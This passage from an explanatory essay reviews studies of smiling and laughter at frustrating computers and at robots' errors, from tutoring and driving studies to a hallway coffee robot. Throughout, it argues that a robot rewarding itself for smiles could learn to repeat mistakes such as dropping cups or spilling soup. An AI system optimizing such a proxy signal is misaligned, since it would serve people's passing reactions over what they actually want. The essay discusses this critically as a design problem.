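An earlier study had also linked smiling to frustration, but weakly. For *Facial Features for Affective State Detection in Learning Environments*, McDaniel, D'Mello and colleagues (2007) filmed 28 undergraduates using AutoTutor, a conversational computer tutor, for 32 minutes. Two trained judges identified moments of emotion, and two other people coded the facial movements in 212 clips from just before those moments. AU12, which pulls up the lip corners in a smile, was the only movement that correlated with frustration in both coders' results. The correlation was about 0.16, compared with about 0.5 for delight. A statistical model that used only the face identified frustration no better than chance.

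Witchel, Claxton and colleagues (2018), in *A trigger-substrate model for smiling during an automated formative quiz*, studied smiles after individual mistakes. They had 44 people aged 18 to 35 take a computerized geography quiz with nine multiple-choice questions, lasting just under three minutes, and used software to measure their smiles from webcam video. Smiling was about five times as common during feedback on their answers as during the rest of the quiz. Participants also smiled significantly more after wrong answers than after right ones.

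Witchel and colleagues do not think these were smiles of frustration. People who got more answers wrong reported more frustration, but people who reported more frustration or more happiness did not smile more. Only engagement, meaning how absorbed people were in the quiz, was associated with smiling. The researchers suggest that engagement makes people ready to smile and that the noises the quiz made after a wrong answer may have triggered the smiles. In a statement from the University of Brighton (2018), Witchel called engagement "a social fuel for smiling", even for someone alone with a computer.

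The evidence against frustration is not conclusive. The participants rated the quiz as a whole, so someone could have been briefly annoyed after each mistake and still reported little frustration at the end. Whichever explanation is right, a robot that scored these smiles as praise would have wrongly concluded that people preferred to give incorrect answers.

*Driver Frustration Detection from Audio and Video in the Wild* (Abdić, Fridman and colleagues, 2016) studied frustration in a more realistic setting, using recordings of drivers on real roads entering addresses into a car's navigation system by voice. Afterwards, the drivers rated their frustration with the system from 1 to 10. From 80 drivers, the researchers selected 20 whose faces were clearly visible, half with ratings of 1 to 3 and half with ratings of 7 to 9.

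Smiling was common among the frustrated drivers, while the satisfied ones showed relatively little emotion. On a web page about the study, Abdić and colleagues show a driver who looks frustrated and one who does not. The driver who looks frustrated had rated their frustration 1, and the other had rated theirs 9.

The researchers trained a program on 615 video clips of drivers' faces as the system talked. It distinguished clips of frustrated drivers from clips of satisfied ones with 81 percent accuracy. The smile score was only the fifth most useful input, behind three measures of the face's position in the picture and one of head tilt, so the accuracy does not mean that frustrated smiles are easy to recognize. Abdić and colleagues also do not report what share of the frustrated drivers smiled. Each driver gave one rating for the whole navigation task, so a driver who was frustrated overall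 may have been amused at the moment of the smile.

*Protocol for Eliciting Driver Frustration in an In-vehicle Environment* (2019) describes a larger experiment with a deliberately frustrating voice assistant. The researchers told 105 people that part of their pay depended on getting an Amazon Alexa device to do things such as play a radio station or send a message. A hidden experimenter controlled the device's replies and made it misunderstand, ignore or interrupt the participants. Everyone did the tasks once while driving a simulator and once without driving.

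The researchers analyzed 74 of the participants. For every task, people reported more frustration when they were also driving, and software that looked for joy in the face and laughter in the voice also gave higher readings on average. The study compared the same people doing the same tasks with and without driving, which is an advantage over the web form and the baby video. But driving changes more than frustration, and a high joy reading doesn't prove that someone smiled.

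The MIT and driving studies are not fully independent. McDuff worked on both the 2012 study and the road study, and Picard co-founded Affectiva, the company whose software scored the faces in both driving studies. The tutor and quiz studies came from other groups.

Other studies link frustration to facial movements other than smiling. In *Recognizing Frustration of Drivers From Face Video Recordings and Brain Activation Measurements*, Ihme, Unni and colleagues (2018) had 30 people drive a simulator as parcel couriers, with six minutes for each delivery and a small bonus for arriving on time. On some drives, red lights, roadworks and slow cars delayed them. The frustrated drivers tended to raise their chins, pucker their lips and press them together. The software also tracked AU12, the pulling up of the lip corners in a smile, but Ihme and colleagues did not single it out. *Dogs and humans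 respond to emotionally competent stimuli by producing different facial actions* likewise linked frustration in naturalistic videos of people to a raised chin, pressed lips and tightened mouth corners.

This suggests that the 90 percent figure should not be applied to every kind of frustration. It does not show that frustrated people never smile, because a movement equally common in calm and frustrated drivers would not count as a sign of frustration.

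### What the smile might be doing

Smiling was a sign of frustration at a web form but not in traffic, so it may not simply be part of how frustration looks. Unlike a red light, the web form addressed the students directly, and a synthetic voice read its messages aloud. The navigation system and the voice assistant also spoke. Perhaps the results are mixed because people smile at a frustrating machine when it behaves somewhat like a conversation partner.

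That would fit the idea that the smile is for an audience. Hoque and Picard considered whether the students were being polite, since they were all MIT colleagues, but noted that each was alone in the room. In the later paper, Hoque and colleagues cite Fridlund's experiment with absent friends and suggest that the students may have been showing an imaginary listener that they were annoyed but putting up with it. The students may also have had a real audience in mind, since they were speaking to a camera and someone was going to watch the recording.

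*Smiling in Pain* (Kunz, Prkachin and Lautenbacher, 2013) tested more directly whether people smile for the experimenter when they feel bad. The researchers applied heat to the legs of 100 people (50 couples). Each person was tested in three situations: alone, with their partner, and with an experimenter. Overall, people smiled in 19 percent of the painful trials. When they were alone or with their partner, they smiled more at painful heat than at harmless heat. People in pain smiled more when their partner was present, but less when the experimenter was.

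The result makes it less likely that people smile through a bad experience mainly to please an experimenter, although the study tested pain rather than frustration, and the people who were alone knew they were being filmed. Kunz and colleagues think the smiles may help secure support from someone close. They counted only AU12, because people in pain raise their cheeks anyway. Someone who smiles in pain may therefore show both parts of a Duchenne smile without enjoying anything.

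Hoque and Picard also suggest that smiling helps people cope, and they point out that MIT graduate students have probably had practice at carrying on when things go wrong. They note, as an objection, that the employees in the acted condition were accomplished researchers who should have coped just as well, yet did not smile. The objection is weak because people acting frustration have nothing to cope with. A better test would be whether people who smile after an error recover faster or persist longer, which none of these experiments measured.

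Abdić and colleagues offer a simpler explanation for the drivers' smiles, which is that a conversation "lost-in-translation" is partly entertaining. A driver who asks for Beacon Street and gets a baffling reply may find it funny, even if they are fed up by the end of the task. Robot researchers have tended to explain smiles at robots' failures as frustration, but some of those smiles may also come from amusement, in which case only the fourth premise fails.

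## Amusement at a robot's mistake

Amusement at a machine's mistake is an exception only to the fourth premise, that someone who feels good about an action wants it repeated. The driver who laughs at the navigation system's baffling reply is sincerely amused but still wants to get to Beacon Street. Software that could distinguish every sincere smile from every polite one would still treat the driver's smile as praise.

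### Why mistakes are funny

Incongruity theory holds that people are amused by things that conflict with their expectations, according to *Who's Laughing Now?* (2025), a survey of research on computer-generated humor. Robots' mistakes fit this description, since many people expect machines to work. But the theory also predicts amusement at things people are unlikely to find funny. McGraw and Warren point out in *Benign Violations* (2010) that accidentally killing a loved one would be incongruous too.

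McGraw and Warren propose that people are amused when they see something as a violation and as benign at the same time. A violation is anything that threatens their sense of how the world ought to be. It can seem benign if another norm makes it acceptable, if they don't care much about the norm it breaks, or if it feels remote or hypothetical. Tickling fits this account because it is a mock attack.

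A robot dropping a cup also fits this account. The drop is a violation because the robot was supposed to bring the cup to the table, but it is fairly benign if the cup was cheap and empty. A guest should find it funnier than the owner does, because the owner has to buy a new cup.

McGraw and Warren tested their account on moral violations. They had 66 people on a university campus read four short scenarios, each in an ordinary version and a version with a violation. In one, a father tells his son to do whatever he wishes with his ashes, and the son either buries them or snorts them. On average, 44 percent of readers said a violation made them laugh, compared with 5 percent for the ordinary versions. About six in ten of the laughs at violations came from readers who also judged the behavior wrong.

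This is fairly direct evidence against the fourth premise. Those readers might have enjoyed another similar story, but presumably they did not want more sons to snort their fathers' ashes. These readers had reported their own laughter, so in a second experiment an assistant watched 73 people's faces as they read about the ashes. Of those who read about the snorting, 32 percent smiled or laughed, compared with 8 percent of those who read about the burial.

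Another experiment varied the harm in a story about a man's sexual contact with his kitten. Thirty-six students each read a version in which the kitten either purred or whined. The purring version amused 61 percent of its readers and the whining version 28 percent, but 72 percent of each group judged the behavior wrong. The groups were small, but a robot that used amusement to measure approval would have found a large difference between them, although their moral judgments showed none.

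Applied to robots, the account predicts little amusement when everything goes right, a lot when the robot makes a small, harmless mistake, and less as the harm or loss grows. An owner might laugh when the robot drops a spoon, smile weakly when it drops a good cup, and not smile at all when it drops a full kettle. The decline may be gradual, since more than a quarter of the students were amused even when the kitten suffered. So a robot might recognize its worst mistakes by the absence of a smile, but people would often smile at its minor ones.

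Research on robots that make jokes is consistent with this prediction. *Predicting humor effectiveness of robots for human line cutting* cites a study by Yang and colleagues in which people rated a service robot higher if it responded to a failure with humor, provided the failure was not severe. But that study tested the robot's reply, and people may react differently to the failure itself.

McGraw and Warren also suggest that laughter signals to other people that a violation is "indeed okay". Here "okay" means only that no serious harm has been done, not that anyone approves of the violation. A host who laughs when a guest breaks a glass is telling the guest not to worry, but would still prefer that the guest not break another. If McGraw and Warren are right, this kind of laugh signals both that something has gone wrong and that it doesn't matter much.

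### Amusement and gloating

People also smile sincerely at a robot's mistakes when they gloat, meaning they take pleasure in the failure itself. Norwegian SciTech News' *Can Pepper the robot be a good playmate?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people threw balls of paper at a trash can as teammates or opponents of a humanoid robot named Pepper. Some participants admitted that it was especially satisfying when Pepper missed.

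People should gloat more when a rival loses more, but be less amused when a mistake does more harm. If Pepper misses the deciding throw, its opponent will probably enjoy the miss more than an earlier one, even though it is no funnier. People can also be amused when they are on the losing side and have nothing to gloat about. Honig and Oron-Gilad (2018), in *Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction*, describe a study of a robot that cheated at rock-paper-scissors by changing its hand gesture. Players reacted with surprise, amusement and occasionally anger.

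The two are harder to separate if superiority theory is right. This theory, which *Who's Laughing Now?* traces to Plato, Aristotle and Hobbes, holds that people find things funny because they feel superior to someone. But it doesn't easily explain why people laugh when tickled, and it probably explains only some laughter.

Players who gloat when Pepper misses a throw would not approve of a policy of missing, because they want to beat a robot that is trying to win. The players who enjoyed competing also liked having a clear goal and a challenge, and Pepper would take the challenge away if it learned from their smiles to miss every time. Gloating can still look like approval, even under a strict definition, since Pepper's opponent wants it to miss the next throw too.

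### The faulty robot in Salzburg

*To Err Is Robot* (Mirnig, Stollnberger and colleagues, 2017) reports the best-known experiment on enjoying a robot's errors, which involved no rivalry. The researchers invited 45 people, mostly students, to a laboratory at the University of Salzburg. Each participant stood in front of a NAO, a small humanoid robot controlled by a researcher hidden behind a bookshelf. The robot asked ten questions and then gave the participant ten tasks with LEGO bricks. Each session took about 12 minutes.

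The robot worked perfectly for 24 participants and made eight planned errors with the other 21. Four were social norm violations, which break the expected course of an interaction, and four were technical failures, in which the robot seems to malfunction. The researchers later used the videos to count participants' reactions towards the robot, such as remarks, smiles, frowns, movements and shifts of gaze.

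| Session | Error | Type | Average reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | Stays silent for 15 seconds | Social norm violation | 1.69 |
| Interview | Cuts the participant off | Social norm violation | 1.44 |
| Interview | Stops in the middle of a word | Technical failure | 0.95 |
| Interview | Says the same sentence six times | Technical failure | 1.63 |
| LEGO | Tells the participant to throw three blocks on the floor | Social norm violation | 1.16 |
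| LEGO | Stays silent for 15 seconds | Social norm violation | 1.00 |
| LEGO | Repeats the word "yellow" as if stuck | Technical failure | 2.00 |
| LEGO | Repeatedly fails to grasp an object | Technical failure | 2.63 |

Afterwards, the participants rated the robot on scales from 1 to 5. Those who had met the faulty robot liked it more, rating it 4.30 on average, compared with 3.93 for the flawless one (p = 0.044). They did not consider it significantly less intelligent (3.33 against 3.23) or less humanlike (1.97 against 2.33).

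The difference in liking is weak evidence on its own. Mirnig and colleagues had predicted it, which strengthens the evidence, but they compared three ratings. If errors affected none of the ratings, and the ratings were independent, at least one comparison would still be statistically significant at the usual threshold about 14 percent of the time.

Smiles and laughs were common in the videos. Two recordings failed, which left 19 people and 152 error situations, or periods when the robot did something wrong. The researchers counted 224 reactions, including 59 smiles or laughs, about three per person. Only gaze shifts were more common, at 69. Of the smiles and laughs, 29 occurred during social norm violations and 30 during technical failures. Since one error could draw several reactions, people smiled or laughed in at most 39 percent of the error situations. Mirnig and colleagues coded only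 the videos of the faulty robot, so their count can't show whether people smiled more at errors than at correct behavior.

When the robot told people to throw blocks on the floor, 17 of the 19 did and the other two bent down and placed them there. Mirnig and colleagues interpret the laughter at this request as slight discomfort rather than amusement, so the second premise (that the smile expresses a good feeling) may be false for some of these reactions.

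In the interviews that followed, 10 people said something positive about the mistakes. Their comments included "funny" and "friendly", and one person said a robot that did everything smoothly would be scary because it would be too human-like. Seven people reacted negatively, with comments such as "unpleasant" and "confusing". One had thought the mistake was their own.

In these answers, people described how they felt about the errors, but not whether they wanted more of them. When asked separately what they would change about the interaction, seven people said the faulty behavior. Mirnig and colleagues don't report how many of those seven had also described the errors positively. The other 14 did not necessarily approve of the errors, because the question was open-ended and they may have thought of something else.

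People may have been smiling at the failed grasp, but they were also trying to get the robot to stop making the mistake. The robot had asked them to build a face showing their current mood, place it in the robot's hands and say "grasp!" Most built a happy face. When the robot failed to close its hands on it, people repeated the command, saying it about four times on average and as many as seven. Of the eight errors, this one drew the most reactions.

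### Liking the robot for its mistakes

Mirnig and colleagues attribute the higher liking to the pratfall effect, the idea that people become more attractive when they blunder. The name comes from Aronson, Willerman and Floyd's *The effect of a pratfall on increasing interpersonal attractiveness* (1966). That study found a narrower effect, in which a blunder made people like a person of superior ability more but a person of average ability less. The blunder had no significant effect by itself.

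A robot would therefore benefit from a mistake only if people already considered it superior. Mirnig and colleagues argue that people do, because films and news reports present robots as flawless. But their participants rated the intelligence of even the flawless NAO only slightly above the middle of the scale. A simpler explanation is that the faulty robot was more entertaining. Most of the participants had never interacted with a robot before, so one that got stuck on the word "yellow" was likely to surprise them.

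In an earlier experiment, Ragni, Rudenko and colleagues (*Errare humanum est*, 2016) had people compete against a robot in a reasoning task and a memory task. According to Mirnig and colleagues' summary, the people whose robot made errors enjoyed the interaction more, but rated the robot as less competent, less reliable and less intelligent. They also performed worse on the tasks. A robot that adjusted its behavior to increase people's enjoyment could learn to keep making errors, even if this worsened their performance.

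Both experiments showed that errors can make an encounter more pleasant. Their results differ on whether errors make a robot seem less intelligent, perhaps because the errors in Ragni and colleagues' experiment were part of the task, while most of those in Salzburg had little to do with the robot's ability to do its job. Some of the enjoyment in the earlier experiment may also have been gloating, since the robot was an opponent.

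Honig and Oron-Gilad caution that the errors in such studies were not critical and mattered little to the participants personally. The benign violation account predicts the most amusement in that situation. People may be less forgiving when they have to rely on the robot. Humanoid Guide's *Pepper robot trust study finds social gestures can backfire* reports that in a Drexel University experiment, Pepper's errors made people trust it and rely on it less, whether or not it used social gestures. Exploratory results suggested that people judged an expressive robot's errors more harshly, as if it had behaved badly rather than malfunctioned.

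### Liking, enjoying and approving

Liking is about the robot as a whole and may last for years, enjoyment is about one episode, and approval is about what the robot should do next time.

*Exploring Teens as Robot Operators, Users and Witnesses in the Wild* gives an example that involves at least the first two. A teenager told a robot to say "Wow" but sent the command several times, so the robot said "Wow, wow, wow, wow". The operator and two other teenagers smiled and laughed, and seemed to enjoy the mistake. Another participant said that a different robot seemed "a little bit real" because it was hard to control. Neither reaction means that the robot should routinely repeat itself.

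A person can enjoy a robot's mistake without approving of it. They approve only if the amusement, minus any harm the mistake does, is worth more to them than having the robot do the job properly. A smile of amusement is evidence of how much they value the amusement, but very little evidence of how much they value having the job done properly. It may also suggest that the mistake did little harm, since people are less amused by harmful mistakes, but that is not enough for approval if the job matters.

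Suppose a toy robot falls over and a child laughs. The fall does no harm and the robot had no important job to do, so *b* and *c* are both close to zero. Even a little amusement is then enough for approval, and the child probably wants the robot to fall over again. Here the fourth premise holds, and the laugh is a good sign of approval. But if the child is racing the robot against a friend's, staying upright matters. The child might still laugh at the fall while wanting the robot to finish the race.

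Suppose a kitchen robot spills soup on the floor while serving dinner, and everyone at the table laughs. They may be just as amused as the child, but somebody has to clean the floor and there is less soup to eat. Honig and Oron-Gilad describe a comparable experiment in which a robotic trash can spilled garbage, asked a person to pick it up and then bowed in thanks. Most people found the experience positive. They may have enjoyed the polite request and the bow, or the novelty of being thanked by a trash can, so their reaction is not good evidence that they wanted the robot to spill garbage.

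Sometimes the person explicitly asks for the mistake again. Suppose a robot calls the dog to dinner and badly mispronounces the dog's name, and the owner laughs and says, "Do that again!" The owner now wants the robot to perform the mispronunciation for them, which can look like approval of using it to call the dog. The robot should learn to mispronounce the name when asked, but should probably still pronounce it correctly at the dog's next mealtime.

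The owner might also want to keep using the mispronunciation as a family joke, which would be approval of the mistake. The laugh would be the same either way, so the robot would have to ask or see what the owner says the next time it calls the dog.

### Whether amusement should count as a reward

One could object that amusement is part of what people want from a robot. If an owner enjoys a clumsy robot more than an efficient one, it seems wrong for an engineer to decide that only efficiency counts. Some researchers take a related view of failure. *Designing with Fallibility*, by Muravyov and Cila, describes work that treats robots' failures as opportunities to enrich design rather than as problems to eliminate. Mirnig and colleagues recommend that designers embrace the imperfections of social robots, but say that applications where safety matters must work without defects.

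The objection is right that amusement has value, and the comparison above already includes it as *a*. A robot is therefore partly right to give a smile some positive weight. Its mistake is to treat the amusement as the person's whole judgment of the action, ignoring the spilled soup and the missed dinner.

The amusement may also be worth less if the robot responds to it by repeating the mistake. A mistake is funny partly because it is unexpected, and a robot that spills soup every evening is no longer surprising. The surprise may take a while to wear off, since the teenagers in *Exploring Teens as Robot Operators, Users and Witnesses in the Wild* often stayed engaged after several errors. But those errors caused them little trouble, while somebody has to clean up the soup each time. So even an owner who was glad about the first spill could have good reason not to want a robot that had learned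 to repeat it.

Robots can often be funny without making the mistake worse or more frequent. *Oh F**k! How Do People Feel about Robots that Leverage Profanity?* (2025) reports three studies of robots that responded verbally to their own failures, sometimes by cursing. The cursing made some people laugh, and the studies found almost no downsides. If a robot drops a cup and swears, and its owner laughs at the swearing, the robot would have to attribute the laugh to what it said and not to the drop. A robot that equally rewards everything it did just before the laugh would learn to drop cups as well as swear.

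The objection is strongest for robots whose main purpose is to entertain. A robot comedian's job is to make people laugh, and researchers have trained robots to be funny by rewarding them for their audience's reactions. Some people also like a rude robot more than others do, so the cursing studies recommend adapting robots to individuals. An owner who wants a clumsy robot should be able to have one, but a laugh at one dropped cup is poor evidence that the owner wants one.

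## How often people smile or laugh when a robot fails

If a robot treats smiles as praise, the harm this does depends partly on how often people smile at its failures. Researchers have looked for such smiles in laboratories, on a city street, in a school and in a university hallway.

The largest count is by Giuliani, Mirnig and colleagues (2015), in *Systematic analysis of video data from different human–robot interaction studies*. They reviewed 201 existing videos from five experiments in Germany and Austria, chosen because the robot made at least one error in each. The videos show 137 people, some alone with the robot and some in groups.

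In two of the experiments, a robot bartender took orders and handed over bottles. In another, a robot and a person assembled wooden toys together. A wheeled robot asked pedestrians for directions, and people taught a small humanoid robot to pick up and put down an object by guiding its body by hand. Most of the errors were probably genuine, since the experiments were designed to answer other questions.

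Two coders marked the error situations from the participant's point of view. If the bartender reached for the wrong bottle, for example, the error began when the customer could see which bottle it was going to grasp. The coders found 578 error situations, lasting 18 seconds on average. Smiles were the most common facial expression in these situations, with 314 in total, or about 0.54 per situation. The coders also counted 98 laughs, or about 0.17 per situation, along with 124 grimaces and 46 raised eyebrows.

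These figures count individual signals, so a customer who smiled three times while the bartender kept asking for the same order would add three to the total. People therefore smiled in at most 54 percent of the error situations. The true share must be lower, because the counts vary so much that some situations must have contained several smiles.

Giuliani and colleagues compared the error situations in three ways, and all the differences below were statistically significant.

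| Error situations | Number | Smiles per situation | Laughs per situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical failures | 151 | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| Social norm violations | 427 | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| Experimenter visible | 420 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| Experimenter not visible | 158 | 0.41 | 0.01 |
| Groups | 257 | 0.71 | 0.30 |
| Single users | 321 | 0.37 | 0.05 |

The significance tests treat the 578 situations as independent, although each person supplied about four on average. Someone who laughs easily could therefore count several times, which makes the differences look more certain than they are.

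### Who else is there

Laughter almost disappeared when the experimenter was out of sight. The average and its spread imply one laugh in those 158 situations, compared with about 92 in the 420 situations where the experimenter was visible. Smiles fell by only about a quarter. This would fit the earlier evidence that laughter and smiling depend on company.

But nobody assigned people at random to a visible or a hidden experimenter. The experimenter was always visible in the bartender and teaching experiments, and usually visible on the street. The toy assembly experiment was the only one in which the experimenter always stayed hidden, behind a poster wall. Most of the 158 situations with a hidden experimenter therefore probably come from that experiment, in which every participant worked alone with the robot at a table full of parts. People looked at objects 0.44 times per situation when the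 experimenter was hidden, compared with 0.02 times when the experimenter was visible. They may have laughed so little with the experimenter hidden because they were busy, or because they had nobody to laugh with.

The comparison between groups and single users has a similar problem, because all the groups were at the bar or on the street. Also, if the coders counted everyone's smiles, a group would have a higher total even if each member smiled no more than a person alone. Comparing groups with single customers at the same bar would have been more informative, but Giuliani and colleagues report only the combined figures.

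They conclude that people don't see a robot as a partner that can interpret a smile, and warn other researchers that an experimenter's presence can skew results. *Using Social Cues to Recognize Task Failures for HRI* (Bremers, Pabst and colleagues, 2023), a review of research on human-robot interaction (HRI), repeats as a general finding that people smile less when nobody else is present. This is plausible, since bowlers smile much more when facing their friends than when facing the pins. But these videos can't separate the effect of an audience from the effect of the task.

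### What kind of failure it is

People smiled about one and a half times as often at technical failures as at social norm violations, and laughed about three times as often. A robot that drops a bottle may be funnier than one that asks the same question twice. People also talked to the robot more during social norm violations, often to repeat what they had just told it, which leaves less time for laughing.

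In the Salzburg experiment with planned errors, everyone who met the faulty robot encountered the same eight errors, and the smiles and laughs divided almost evenly between the two types of failure. The difference in the larger collection may therefore have more to do with which robot failed, and in front of whom, than with the type of failure. The length of the error situations could also explain it, since longer ones give people more time to smile.

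Some robot errors draw no smile because people don't treat them as errors. In *Calling for Backup*, Parreira, Rocha and colleagues (2026) had a robot interrupt Portuguese schoolchildren while they were answering a question. Of the 25 children whose reactions the researchers analyzed, 21 answered the robot's next question without acknowledging the interruption. Adults might have been more offended or smiled politely.

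Giuliani and colleagues describe a 2014 experiment by Carter and colleagues in which people threw a ball to a humanoid robot. People smiled more when the robot reacted to its missed catches, for instance by shrugging.

In the first study in *Oh F**k! How Do People Feel about Robots that Leverage Profanity?*, 76 students watched videos of a robot bumping into a table, knocking over a cup and dropping a pen. The researchers used the same footage each time and changed only what the robot said afterwards. The students rated the robot as funniest when it cursed, less funny when it said something milder such as "Oops", and least funny when it said nothing. The study didn't count laughs, but the ratings suggest that the same failure could draw very different amounts of laughter depending on what the robot says.

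### Whether the smiles meant frustration

Giuliani and colleagues think that the people in their videos smiled because they were frustrated, and that technical failures frustrated them more than social norm violations did. They acknowledge that they have no self-reports of the participants' feelings. Their main support is Hoque and colleagues' finding that 90 percent of students smiled while a web form was frustrating them.

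That finding is about how often frustrated people smile, but the claim about robots depends on how often smiling people are frustrated, which could be much lower.

Other behavior in the videos is consistent with both frustration and amusement. People looked at the experimenter twice as often during technical failures as during social norm violations, and Giuliani and colleagues suggest that they were seeking guidance. Someone who was stuck and frustrated would do that, but someone who found the failure funny might also look over to share the joke. Groups laughed six times as much as single users, and amusement explains this at least as well as frustration does.

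One customer at the robot's bar smiled in a way that is especially hard to explain as frustration. He had already ordered and was watching a companion try to order. The robot didn't understand and kept asking what the companion wanted. The first customer smiled repeatedly, sometimes laughed aloud, and looked back and forth between the robot and his companion. When the experimenter announced that the system had an error, the first customer stopped smiling at once, although the robot kept asking.

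He had little reason to be frustrated, since the order the robot had failed to understand wasn't his. If he was frustrated anyway, the announcement didn't remove the cause. It seems more likely that he was amused by a bartender who wouldn't listen and lost interest when it turned out to be a broken machine. Giuliani and colleagues present the case as a change from a social norm violation to a technical failure. If so, his reaction was the opposite of what their averages would lead us to expect, because he smiled at the violation and stopped when it became a technical failure.

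Bremers and colleagues advise researchers to look for correlations between people's reactions and robots' failures without trying to interpret the reactions. That is sensible advice for detecting failures. A robot that treats smiles as praise is probably wrong whether the person is frustrated or amused, although a different premise fails in each case. The coders included only events that looked like errors from the participant's perspective, and most people presumably don't want a bartender to pick up the wrong bottle again.

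### When the robot fails again

A household robot is likely to repeat the same kind of mistake, and people may react differently to later mistakes than to the first. In *Human strategies for correcting 'human-robot' errors during a laundry sorting task*, Barnard, Galvez Trigo and colleagues (2025) studied repeated errors using a human actor in place of a robot. They told 42 people that they would teach a "trainee robot" to sort laundry, but not that a person would play the robot. The actor wore mirrored sunglasses and waited for spoken instructions and gestures indicating which of four baskets each item should go in.

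There were twelve items. For 16 participants, the actor made no deliberate mistakes. For the other 26, the actor made six mistakes, starting with the fifth item, and either helped correct them or left the participant to correct them. The most common mistake was dropping an item in the wrong basket.

Barnard and colleagues counted 133 laughs, or about three per person. They noted laughs more often in response to errors but don't report how many followed an error, so readers can't calculate a rate per error. Reactions ranged from loud laughter to no visible response.

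People usually reacted less strongly to the last error than to the first. One participant laughed, smiled and bent towards the actor at the first error, but only smiled and said "ok" at the fourth. Barnard and colleagues suggest that people became used to the errors or resigned to them. The weaker reactions also fit the idea that a mistake is funny partly because it is unexpected. But the evidence is the researchers' general observation and some examples, and not everyone followed the pattern. Another participant laughed immediately after the errors on the tenth and eleventh items, said "no" each time, and politely asked for the item to go in the correct basket.

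Some of the laughter was apologetic. One person said "I'm sorry" and laughed, then asked the actor to take an item out of the wrong basket and laughed again. Barnard and colleagues think that people like this felt responsible for the mistake, and some participants did doubt their own instructions. Participants said "sorry" 31 times while dealing with items the actor got wrong, compared with 15 times for the other items. Errors also give people more to talk about, so guilt may not explain the whole increase.

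Some of the laughs may have been at the acting. The actors could choose their own errors within limits, and one threw a piece of clothing at a participant, who laughed and said, "I'm not a basket, this is a basket". An industrial robot arm would be unlikely to make that mistake, and people would probably find it less funny coming from a robot arm.

Liu, Parreira and Ju (2025), in *Training Models to Detect Successive Robot Errors from Human Reactions*, used recordings of 26 people talking to a robot that failed three times in a row, and found that reactions grew stronger as the failures repeated. People first looked confused and changed how they spoke. Later they became visibly frustrated, with raised eyebrows, pursed lips and impatient or demanding voices. Liu and colleagues don't say how often anyone smiled or laughed.

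They also trained programs on each person's recordings to detect whether an error had occurred. The best program, which used only the face, was 93.5 percent accurate. When the training included reactions to the first failure but not to later ones, accuracy on the later failures fell to 74 percent. This suggests that people's faces looked different by the second and third failures, but part of the drop may come from how the best program was tested. Liu and colleagues had shuffled the data before dividing it into training and test sets, so that program could have been tested on video frames recorded a fraction of a second away from frames it had trained on.

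The laundry and conversation results are compatible if repetition makes a mistake less surprising, which should reduce laughter, but can also keep a person from a goal for longer, which should increase frustration. People in the laundry task could correct each mistake and move on to the next item, whereas each failure in the conversation left them no closer to their goal.

Children's reactions to the same kind of conversation partly support this explanation. After the interruption test, Parreira, Rocha and colleagues had the robot tell each of 59 children, aged 8 to 10, to ask it to call the researcher back into the room. The robot answered the first three requests with "Sorry I do not understand". The researchers analyzed the reactions of 50 of the children. Confusion was the main reaction at first, but frustration increased with each failure and was the most common emotion after the third.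 Amusement stayed at about the same low level throughout.

One child moved closer to the robot, repeated the request at greater length, looked frustrated after the third failure and searched for the researcher. Finally the child asked again, politely and with a humorous smile. A robot that treated smiles as a sign of success would have recorded its first success with this child then, when its failures had become hardest to tolerate.

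### A coffee robot in a hallway

People in laboratories know that someone has planned the session, and they can't easily walk away. Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or 'Noise'*, wanted to know how people react when they are free to leave. They set up a coffee-making robot arm in a university hallway and ran it for about three weeks, six hours at a time. Experimenters came only to restock it, and only when nobody was using it. Anyone who stepped over a taped line and agreed to be recorded could order coffee or hot chocolate on a touch screen.

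The researchers programmed four errors to occur at random, such as leaving out the coffee capsule or not putting a cup under the machine. The robot then corrected these errors, so people received the drinks they had paid for. It also made unplanned errors that it couldn't correct, including dropping a capsule on the floor.

The recordings cover 49 people in 39 interactions, 26 with one person and 13 with groups of two to seven. The robot made 43 errors, and people reacted visibly or audibly to 42 of them. They smiled at 60 percent of the errors, laughed at 35 percent, looked shocked at 23 percent and grimaced at 21 percent. Because there were so few errors, the true rate of smiling in similar settings could plausibly be between about 45 and 75 percent.

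People laughed at about a third of these errors with no experimenter in sight, whereas the earlier videos contained only one laugh in 158 such situations. So people can laugh without an experimenter present, and the earlier result may be largely because participants in the toy assembly experiment had no companions. Stiber and colleagues don't give separate smiling rates for groups and single customers, but their other percentages imply that 23 of the 43 errors occurred in front of groups. Everyone in the groups reacted to the errors in some way, while some of the people who were alone did not.

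Groups also talked far more, averaging 69 sentences per interaction compared with 3 for people alone. When one member reacted, others often responded and added their own explanations of what had gone wrong. A smile in a group might therefore be a response to a friend's joke about the robot rather than to the robot. Stiber and colleagues found that passersby and phones also triggered smiles. People smiled at some point outside the errors in 62 percent of the interactions, but interactions lasted more than five minutes on average, which left much more time to smile than a single error did.

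Timing was another difficulty, because people took an average of 19 seconds to react after an error first became visible, and the delay varied widely. By then the robot could have started something else. After it dropped the capsule on the floor, for example, it went through the motions of inserting one, closed the machine and brewed plain hot water. A customer who laughed at the hot water would have been reacting to the result of a mistake made several steps earlier. Of the 22 errors that the robot didn't correct straight away, 14 drew further reactions as their consequences appeared.

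Repeated errors changed how people behaved here too. In 13 interactions the robot made more than one error. In 46 percent of these, people lost interest, such as by looking at their phones or walking away, and in 69 percent they physically helped the robot. They made negative remarks in 54 percent, and some jeered at the robot, including one who said in Chinese that it was "a little stupid". If they smiled as they jeered, they may have been enjoying themselves, but that wouldn't mean they wanted the robot to make another error.

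Some smiles in the hallway probably did show approval. Of the seven people who started more than one interaction, three reacted when the robot succeeded at something it had failed at before. One leaned in, smiled and gave a thumbs up. An observer who didn't know about the earlier failure might not understand why someone would be so pleased that the robot had picked up a capsule.

Stiber and colleagues conclude that people reliably react to a robot's errors outside the laboratory, but that the reactions are "noisy", meaning it is hard to tell what caused them or what they mean. They recommend that robots use context, such as where a person is looking and whether several people in a group react together. They add that a reaction that is useless for detecting errors may still carry information about what people prefer.

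The customers may not be typical of people who live with a robot. They had volunteered to try a new machine, and people filmed it in 44 percent of the interactions. Most of those who came back stopped filming, so the novelty wore off fairly quickly, and people may have smiled less as it did. The stakes were also low, because the robot corrected many of its errors and the worst likely outcome was not getting a coffee.

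### People who only watch

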